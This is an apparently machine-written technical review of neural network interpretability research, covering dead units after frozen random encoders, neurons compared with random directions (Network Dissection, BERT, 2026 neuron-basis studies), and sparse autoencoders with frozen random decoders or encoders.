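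The first row does not match the individual runs. Norton's appendix lists five agents for Pong without sticky actions, with 3, 4, 6, 8 and 8 active units. The counts of 1 and 2 come from agents that trained with sticky actions in different software and played badly, averaging between −0.9 and −11.5 on a scale from −21 to 21. An agent with three active units finished with a score of 18.8. But the range of 3–8 without sticky actions overlaps with the range of 5–11 with them, and one agent that trained with them throughout also ended with three active units, so the evidence that sticky actions raise the count is weak.

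Norton checked the counts by setting units to zero in trained agents. In Pong, zeroing the inactive units barely changed the score, while zeroing the active ones reduced it to −21, the worst possible. In Breakout, zeroing the active units reduced scores from between 221 and 351 to about 2. The agents therefore rely on the active units, though a unit that is almost always at zero could contribute little anyway.

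Freeway was the exception. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and pressing "up" at every step earns about 65% of the best score without looking at the screen. Several frozen agents learned this policy. Silencing their active units had no effect, and one scored 21.1 with no active units because its biases alone produced the action. The table includes only the two frozen agents whose scores collapsed in the test. These two scored 20.8 and 21.2, no better than an agent that ignores the screen, so their 5 and 2 active units are weak evidence of how many variables the game requires.

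The complexity estimates are also loose. Norton based them on what a player needs to know. A published annotation of the games' memory labels 6 variables for Pong, 10 for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders. These numbers put the games in the same order as the estimates but do not closely match the counts. There were only two frozen agents for Space Invaders. The comparison within Pong used three random encoders, and only about three in 20 passed an early screening under that training scheme.

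A small number of active units also does not mean that each unit represents one feature. Norton examined the Pong agent with three active units. One unit's output barely distinguished between the agent's actions, yet silencing it cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4. A linear fit to any one unit explained at most 27% of the variance in the agent's estimate of future rewards, but a small nonlinear network given all three explained 99%. Norton estimates that Pong involves five variables: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's height. Three units are too few to give each variable its own coordinate, so the layer has not disentangled them by the definitions used here.

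### What the number of active units measures

Later the same year, Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew the complexity reading. The new explanation depends on what Norton calls the offset of the encoder's output $h$:

$$\gamma=\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(h)}}$$

The offset is the distance from zero to the average output, divided by the total spread around that average. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so its pixels have an offset of 25. Random filters treat the average screen and the deviations from it alike, so the offset stays roughly the same through the encoder. Over 24 random encoders, the median offset was 27.5 for Pong, 2.9 for Breakout and 1.3 for Space Invaders. Pong, which has the largest offset, also has the fewest active units.

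A ReLU unit switches on at a hyperplane, and a random hyperplane can easily miss a tight cloud of points far from zero. By a rough calculation for random weights without a bias, the share of units whose hyperplane passes within two standard deviations of the cloud's centre is 6% at Pong's offset, about half at Breakout's and 86% at Space Invaders'. Each of the other units stays on, or stays off, for nearly every screen. A unit that is off for every screen has a gradient of zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Large training steps can also switch off units that were on, although Norton has weaker evidence for this.

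Training the encoder removes the problem, because the error signal reaches the encoder. In Pong, trained encoders reduced their own offset from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4. Frozen encoders cannot do this, so Norton reduced the offset by subtracting the average screen from every screen. With the same game and the same six random encoders, the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. (These counts include any unit that switches on for at least 1% of screens; under the original rule, the count after subtraction is 38–53.) The subtraction does not change Pong's complexity, so the count cannot be a measure of that complexity. Adding a fixed vector to the encoder's output, with the screens unchanged, similarly raised or lowered the count. Both changes also altered the overall size of the layer's inputs, and Norton has not separated the effect of size from that of the offset in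 the agents.

One earlier result fits the new account less well. If chance determines whether each unit stays live, a wider layer should keep more live units, but Pong agents with layers of 32, 64 and 128 units had similar numbers of them. There were only six such agents, and the two with 128 units had 5 and 14 live units.

Subtracting the average also made learning much faster. On ordinary screens, none of the six frozen agents reached a training score of 18 within 50 million steps. After the subtraction, all six did so within 5 million, about as fast as agents with trained encoders on ordinary screens. The positions of the ball and paddles were already linearly readable on ordinary screens, with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. Those scores do not mean that the random encoder separated the positions, because a sum of the pixels, each weighted by its coordinate, already gives the position of a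 single ball of constant brightness. More likely, the encoder preserved information that was already linearly readable, and the trained layer after it could not use that information until the average was subtracted.

The result was different in Breakout, where subtracting the average screen left more units alive but average training scores stayed between 21 and 24, compared with 219 to 241 for trained encoders on ordinary screens. Some offset remained, and Norton does not know whether that or another property of the random features keeps these agents' scores low. Reducing the learning rate of the first trained layer kept 36 to 46 units alive in Breakout, but those agents scored lower than before.

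The same geometry affects sparse autoencoders, which also train a ReLU layer on fixed inputs. The GPT-2 activations Norton used have an offset of only 0.9, but at a high learning rate, 41% of the latents were dead after training. Subtracting the average activation reduced this to 0.5%.

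## Are random directions as interpretable as neurons?

A random projection with a single output measures the activations along one random direction. To test whether that direction is interpretable, researchers take its dot product with many activation vectors and look for something shared by the inputs with the highest values. They run the same test on single neurons for comparison. If random directions do as well, the neurons are one arbitrary set of axes among many, and there is little point in explaining a network neuron by neuron.

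### What a rotation keeps and what it changes

To replace all $n$ neuron axes at once, draw a random $n\times n$ matrix $Q$ whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and use $Qa$ in place of the activation vector $a$. Apart from a possible reflection, this rotates the space. Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix,

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qa)=w\cdot a$$

so every linear probe $w$ has an equivalent $Qw$ on the rotated activations. The two probes also have the same length, so even a penalty on squared weights does not favour one over the other. As with Elhage and colleagues' random invertible matrix, the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse, here $Q^\top$.

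A random rotation does change individual coordinates, and it is equally likely to turn a fixed activation vector into any vector of the same length. Suppose one neuron out of 256 has value 1 and the rest are at zero. After the rotation, all 256 entries are nonzero, typically about 1/16 in size, and the largest is about 0.19. A linear probe can still recover the original neuron from a weighted sum of the entries, but someone inspecting one entry at a time would not find it.

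One reason to expect the original axes to matter in a trained network is that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the space before the ReLU changes what the layer computes. Training could therefore align features with neurons, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Two experiments with opposite answers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions in a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs. For each neuron and each of several random directions, they displayed the held-out images with the highest readings. One neuron picked out digits with a rounded lower stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. They could see no difference in quality between the two sets of images,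 and concluded that the meaning lay in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, put the same question to a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, but replaced judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the threshold that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. They then compared the region above the threshold, $M$, with the region that carries a given label, $L$:

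$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio was above 0.04, and counted the distinct concepts that the layer's 256 units detected. A full random rotation lowered the count by 80%. With partial rotations, the count fell as the rotation grew.

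| | Szegedy and colleagues | Bau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New axes | Separate random directions | Random rotation of all 256 axes |
| Evidence for each axis | A row of top images | Top 0.5% of image locations |
| Judgement | By eye | Overlap with labelled concepts |
| Result | As meaningful as neurons | 80% fewer concepts detected |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the first method uses only the images at the extreme end of each axis. Ten images out of 50,000, the size of AlexNet's usual validation set, are the top 0.02%. Suppose a random direction's readings are mostly noise with a standard deviation of 1, but ten images contain a bright red bus, which adds 6. Noise alone rarely takes any of 50,000 readings beyond 4.5, so the buses make up nearly all of the top ten and the direction looks like a bus detector. But the top 0.5% is 250 images, and about 240 of them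 have nothing to do with buses.

A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), contains a real case of this. The top images for the rotated axis that best matches "head" look highly consistent, but the axis scores lower over the whole dataset than the best single neuron. For most other concepts, the neuron was better by both measures.

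The score also has weaknesses. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, because if the two regions are the same size, an overlap of 8% is enough to make a unit a "detector". Zhou and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the counts but not the order of the networks. A unit that responds to something outside the 1,197 concepts scores badly even if it is interpretable. The score counts distinct concepts, so it would also fall if many rotated axes matched the same few common ones. But none of these problems obviously favours neurons over rotated axes by close to a factor of five, and Zhou and colleagues found that the count dropped again when they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet.

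The rotation barely changed classification accuracy. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of a network that was 50.3% accurate and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% on the original activations and 51.7% on randomly rotated ones. How well features line up with neurons is therefore separate from how well a network can use them, and this alignment seems to depend on details of training. Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of detected concepts but left accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

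### Directions whose meaning depends on the dataset

Top inputs can mislead even when annotators work blind. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or a random sample.

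| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering nearly seven of the ten sentences. Samples this small could still hide a difference of up to 20 percentage points in how often patterns occur. But the patterns differed from one source to another. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in the novels, they described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

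Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the shape of the data. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to lie close together and resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, which a linear classifier can identify with high accuracy, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each dataset. This can happen even if the direction encodes no concept. This account also explains why Szegedy and colleagues, who used one dataset per network, saw meaning in the random directions they examined.

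Some directions do have a meaning that holds more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily along each neuron's axis. It did for 27% of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia sets. If the trends in the two sources were unrelated, about 3% of pairs would have the same trend in both. In fact 5.9% did, roughly double, so the sources share some structure, but most trends appear in only one.

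The "neurons" in this experiment are the 768 entries of BERT's final-layer output vector, not the units inside a layer that individually pass through a nonlinearity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, note that there is little reason to expect features to line up with the entries of the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to. A tie between BERT's entries and random directions is therefore about what one would expect, and it is little evidence about the kind of neurons Bau and colleagues tested.

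### Random directions against learned ones

Cunningham and colleagues used random directions as a baseline for sparse autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose residual stream vectors have 512 entries. They compared its latents with random directions, individual entries of the residual stream, and the output of principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), using 150 features from each.

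To score a feature, a language model read passages in which the feature was active, wrote a short description, and used that description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19.

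In the early layers, the autoencoder's learned latents scored far higher than random directions and all the other baselines, but their advantage shrank with depth. ICA matched them by layer 4, and in the final layer they were barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well there, or that later features are harder to describe from the text that activates them because their role is to influence the output.

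The comparison could have been unfair because a learned latent has a bias, usually negative, that sets its output to zero on weak inputs, whereas Cunningham and colleagues only set the negative readings of a random direction to zero. But giving random directions a comparable threshold makes little difference to their scores, so the learned latents' advantage seems to come from their directions. These results show that some directions in the residual stream are easier to describe than a random one. They don't show whether the neurons inside the layers are also easier to describe.

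### The return to neurons in 2026

For several years, most researchers assumed that individual neurons were not interpretable and used sparse autoencoders instead. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to publish the early examples of neurons with unrelated meanings, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

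Cammarata thinks many neurons seem mixed because they gradually branch out from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The best-known mixed neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

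In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Cammarata has since used newer AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 of that model's 307,200 neurons, and estimates that about 70% have a single main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The most widely circulated comparison, from 1.7% to 90%, uses figures from different models and different criteria, and *I Can See Everything*, a round-up of the reactions, warns against treating them as directly comparable.

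According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look mixed. Cammarata accepts that the percentage of single-meaning neurons depends on the definition, especially on how many weak activations it includes. A high percentage doesn't by itself show that neurons are special, since Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in 82% of random directions. Properties that a random rotation would destroy provide stronger evidence.

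One such property is sparsity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many feedforward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, which left 320 of 4,096, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. After a random rotation of those 4,096 axes, the 320 largest entries would hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length, because the rotation spreads every vector out evenly. Squared length is a rough guide to the effect on predictions, but losing more than 60% of it would very probably raise the error far more. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that neurons give as sparse a description of a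 model's computation as autoencoder latents do.

The case is weaker in some other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for the error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. At 37.9%, the contrast with a random basis is also less sharp, because the largest 37.9% of entries after a random rotation would already hold about 86% of the squared length. The test measures how many neurons a model uses at once, and a sparse neuron can still be hard to interpret.

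Tigges and colleagues tested meaning more directly by having AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, and a random direction might also do well on it if its top passages resemble each other. Simulating the neuron token by token is harder. When they removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted simulated ones, the substitutes repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. Both results apply best to strong activations, which also account for most of neurons' influence.

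### What a neuron adds to the output

All the tests so far start from the inputs that activate an axis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looks at what a neuron does once it is active. Each neuron in a transformer's feedforward layers adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in text about password cracking and in text about the Bible. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although judged by its inputs alone it would clearly seem to mix meanings.

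Shone and Dunlap sampled many such contributions and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. This doesn't mean that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

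A second post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether this is useful in practice. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and output vectors detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, these neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

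The results for BERT's vectors and for feedforward neurons can both be right if superposition occurs mainly in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) argues for this division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. The residual stream must carry far more features than it has dimensions, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do. If the neurons also stored features in superposition, interference would build up to an unworkable level, and the drawbacks of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefits. If Linsefors is right, random directions should do about as well as the coordinate axes in the residual stream and much worse than neurons inside the feedforward layers. Bau and colleagues' result fits the prediction about neurons, although it comes from an image network.

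### Random projections as a measure of smoothness

Random directions can help measure a layer as a whole even when they have no meaning individually. In *Understanding Polysemanticity in Neural Networks through Coding Theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) use random projections to test whether a layer's code is smooth, meaning that a small change to the input makes only a small and steady change to the activations. They link smoothness to interpretability. If a code is smooth, what one learns about one input also applies to similar inputs. This may not hold in a jagged code, where nearly identical inputs can have quite different activations.

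The idea comes from neuroscience, and a simple case shows how it works. Let the input vary along a loop, such as pictures of an object turning through a full circle, with position $\theta$. Suppose that the layer's response contains a component at every frequency $k=1,2,3,\dots$, with variance $k^{-\alpha}$. Projecting the activations on a random normal direction then gives a curve

$$p(\theta)=\sum_{k} k^{-\alpha/2}\,\big(g_k\cos k\theta+h_k\sin k\theta\big)$$

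where $g_k$ and $h_k$ are independent standard normal numbers. Differentiating multiplies each component by $k$, so the average squared slope of the curve is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p'(\theta)^2\big]=\sum_k k^{\,2-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=4$, the sum is 1.55 after ten components and never exceeds 1.65, so the curve looks smooth at any magnification. With $\alpha=2$, every component adds 1, so the sum grows without limit and new jagged detail appears however closely one looks. The threshold between the two cases is $\alpha=3$, or $1+2/d$ for inputs that vary in $d$ independent ways. Carsen Stringer and colleagues published this result in 2019 in a study of mouse visual cortex. A real layer has finitely many components, so in practice "non-differentiable" describes the curve over the range of scales one can measure.

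A random direction suits this measurement because the average squared slope is the same in any rotated coordinate system. A single neuron might be unusually smooth or jagged, but a few random projections give a fair sample of the whole layer. By contrast, the result of interpreting one axis depends entirely on which axis one picks.

### Why a random choice misses the right axes

Even without any randomness, finding the right axes takes more than data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that if a dataset comes from several independent continuous factors, no method can recover those factors from the data alone. The simplest case has two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Now define

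$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normal, with the same variance as before, but each mixes both factors equally. A process that first rotates them back and then generates the data from the result produces exactly the same data as the original process, so no amount of data can show which pair is real. For factors that are not normal, the proof converts each to a normal variable, rotates these variables and converts them back.

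Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with the leading methods of the time. Some models separated the factors well, but the random starting point and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, there seemed to be no way to tell which models had succeeded.

Two kinds of assumption get around the theorem, and the experiments in this section use both. The first is about the model. In a network whose nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, the neurons' axes differ from all other directions, and the results of Bau and colleagues suggest that training makes use of this. The second is about the data. Suppose that 100 features each have their own axis and that each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the rest. A reading along a feature's axis is nonzero on 1% of inputs, but a reading along a random direction is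 nonzero whenever any feature is active, which happens on 63% of inputs. If we assume that features are sparse, we can therefore search for directions whose readings are mostly zero, which is roughly what a sparse autoencoder does.

A random draw relies on neither assumption, and it has almost no chance of succeeding by luck. In a layer of 256 neurons, the probability that a random direction lies within 45° of any neuron's positive or negative axis is below 1 in $10^{25}$, by the bound on large cosines given earlier.

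## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Researchers cannot directly check whether a sparse autoencoder finds a language model's own features, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values. If the scores depend on learned directions, they should fall sharply in these autoencoders. The language model is still fully trained, unlike in the work of Heap and colleagues, who randomised it.

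### What stays random and what learns

| Version | Encoder weights | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | learned | learned |
| Soft-frozen decoder | learned | learned, within cosine 0.8 of a random start |
| Frozen decoder | learned | random |
| Frozen encoder | random | learned |

All of these autoencoders are partly trained. With 73,728 latents and 2,304 entries per activation vector, the encoder and decoder have about 170 million weights each, so even the versions that freeze one of them completely still train half of their weights. With a frozen decoder, each latent adds a fixed random direction to the reconstruction, and the trained encoder determines when to add it and how strongly. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction in the activations, and training sets only its threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the soft-frozen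 version, training can turn each decoder vector by up to 37° from its random starting direction. After each training step, any vector that has turned further is moved back to that limit.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these autoencoders on activations from layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. They repeated the tests on Gemma's layer 19 and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Most of the figures below come from BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens, here an average of 160 per token. The rest come from JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent.

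### Results on the four scores

The table gives averages over three runs at layer 12 with BatchTopK.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

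Only the soft-frozen autoencoder comes close to the fully trained one on reconstruction. Results with JumpReLU are similar: the fully trained autoencoder scores 0.85, the soft-frozen one 0.79, the one with a frozen decoder 0.58 and the one with a frozen encoder 0.60.

To score interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each version. As in Tigges and colleagues' test of neuron descriptions, one language model described each latent and another used the description to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

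This difference is unsurprising, because the score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version has an unrestricted encoder, so its score of 0.88 is little evidence about random activation patterns. The version with a frozen encoder tests these patterns and scores much lower. Some of its latents still have sensible descriptions, as expected given that Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions.

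Sparse probing finds the latents that best predict a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession, and trains a linear probe on those latents alone. With a single latent, the frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the fully trained autoencoder, and at other sparsity levels it sometimes matched it. But this test can barely detect a gap that small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly scored one autoencoder from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with different random seeds, and found that two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The threshold fell to 0.012 with five latents, where the frozen versions score 0.05 to 0.13 below the trained one. Chanin's thresholds leave out variation between training runs, but they suggest that the five-latent test is a better comparison, and the trained autoencoder clearly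 does better on it. Chanin recommends a newer version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five.

The RAVEL editing test replaces some of one token's latent values with those of another. After a successful edit that moves values from "Tokyo" into "Paris", the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of the share of intended changes that occur and the share of other facts that stay the same. At layer 12, the soft-frozen and fully trained autoencoders scored about the same, while the fully frozen versions scored clearly lower.

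The editing scores from the other two layers are much less informative. All versions scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve every other fact. One frozen-decoder run on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder.

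The paper's abstract compares frozen and trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single frozen version nearly matched the trained autoencoder on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen one. Across all layers and architectures, the fully trained autoencoder was better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of the 60 comparisons of one-latent probing and editing. Each version had only three runs, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two versions perform equally well.

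### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but in 2,304 dimensions it leaves a lot of room. Take a feature with a given direction. The closest of 73,728 random vectors typically has a cosine of $c\approx0.09$ with it. (The earlier figure of 0.14 was for the closest pair among all the vectors.) Turning that vector towards the feature until it reaches the limit raises the cosine to

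$$0.8\,c+0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}\approx0.67$$

A cosine of 0.67 is about 32 times the typical value for two random directions. Almost none of this similarity comes from chance alignment at initialization, since even a vector that starts perpendicular to the feature can reach a cosine of 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with real features, because they calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that a given feature lies within cosine 0.8 of any starting vector. That rules out a decoder vector pointing exactly along the feature, but not substantial partial alignment, which may be enough for many purposes. Suppose 160 latents are active with equal strength, and each decoder vector combines 0.6 of a feature direction with 0.8 of its random start. Along any one feature direction, the random parts add up to noise of about $0.8\sqrt{160/2304}=0.21$,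 compared with a signal of 0.6. Later layers that read this direction could still detect the feature, which may be why editing works so well.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column of the table shows the result of the formula above for each limit, and the last row shows the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with a given feature | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
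|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The paper emphasises how little probing and editing change between 0.80 and 0.95, but the step from 0.95 to fully frozen is more revealing. Letting each vector turn by up to 18° (the 0.95 setting) raises the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. The small learned part of each decoder vector therefore contributes much of the performance on both measures. Probing with one latent does not improve in this way, which is consistent with its dependence on the encoder.

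The soft-frozen version was meant to test what Korznikov and colleagues call lazy training. They suggest that small adjustments to nearly random directions achieve most of the reconstruction. After only 5% of its training, a JumpReLU autoencoder's decoder vectors were mostly still near their random starting values, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

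Decoder vectors can, however, move far from their initial directions. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained a matched pair of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 12 million tokens. The unrestricted decoder's vectors ended at a median cosine of 0.23 with their initial directions. In the soft-frozen decoder, where that cosine had to stay at or above 0.8, the median was 0.80, so the typical vector had moved about as far as the limit allowed. Noël's autoencoders differ from those of Korznikov and colleagues in architecture and training, so the speeds of movement are not comparable, but the result shows that the limit can restrict a vector throughout training.

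The fully frozen decoder also contains some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues tried two random initializations. One draws every direction with equal probability. The other draws vectors from a normal distribution with the covariance of 100,000 real activation vectors, then scales them to length one, so they point mostly along directions in which the activations vary a lot. For the main results, they used the initialization that worked better for each version, which was the second for the frozen decoder and the first for the others.

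Matching the covariance raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 with BatchTopK, and from 0.46 to 0.58 with JumpReLU. It made little difference to one-latent probing and did not improve editing. The gain in reconstruction makes sense because the decoder's vectors effectively occupy fewer dimensions, so each is more likely to lie near a given activation vector. If the activations effectively filled 100 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 vectors would have a cosine of about 0.4 with a given feature instead of 0.09. Matching the covariance hurt the frozen encoder, reducing its explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11 with BatchTopK. Random encoder rows that favour high-variance directions probably respond to much the same inputs.

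### Selection from a large random dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when the decoder is nearly random, the encoder mainly learns to select a few useful vectors from a very large dictionary. They present this as a hypothesis, but a simple calculation shows how far selection alone can go. Take an activation vector with a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, and choose the 160 closest of 73,728 random vectors. Their average cosine with it is about $c=0.066$. If they are otherwise unrelated, the best multiple of their sum explains the following share of its squared length:

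$$\frac{kc^2}{1+(k-1)c^2}=\frac{160\times0.0043}{1+159\times0.0043}\approx0.41$$

The frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random scored 0.43. Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, a decoder can score this high without learning any features. If the 160 vectors were chosen at random instead of to fit the activation vector, they would explain almost nothing.

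The second explanation, which concerns sparse probing, is that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with any given concept by chance. These correlations are real and can hold on new data, and their strength depends heavily on how many dimensions the activations effectively fill. Suppose that two classes differ only by a shift along one direction, with equal noise in all directions, and that the best linear probe is 90% accurate. The best of 73,728 random directions would then be about 55% accurate in 2,304 dimensions and about 70% accurate in 100 dimensions. Since real activations vary much more in some directions than others, chance matches could plausibly account for much of the frozen encoder's 64%. They explain the frozen decoder's result less completely, because its encoder learns from the data.

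If size can partly replace learning, learned directions should matter most in small dictionaries. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) found this pattern in a related setting, where a layer expands its input and keeps only the largest outputs. A learned expansion beat a data-independent one at every width, with the largest advantage at the smallest width.

### A test with known features

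On a real model, a low score for a frozen autoencoder doesn't show which features the trained one found. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each with a random direction in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once.

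In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (the last of which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained about 67% of the variance. But with BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The best match expected by chance is about 0.35. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to this strict rule, which allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

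In the second setting, feature frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000. All four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Given how the frequencies were drawn, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder can miss most features and still reconstruct its input fairly well.

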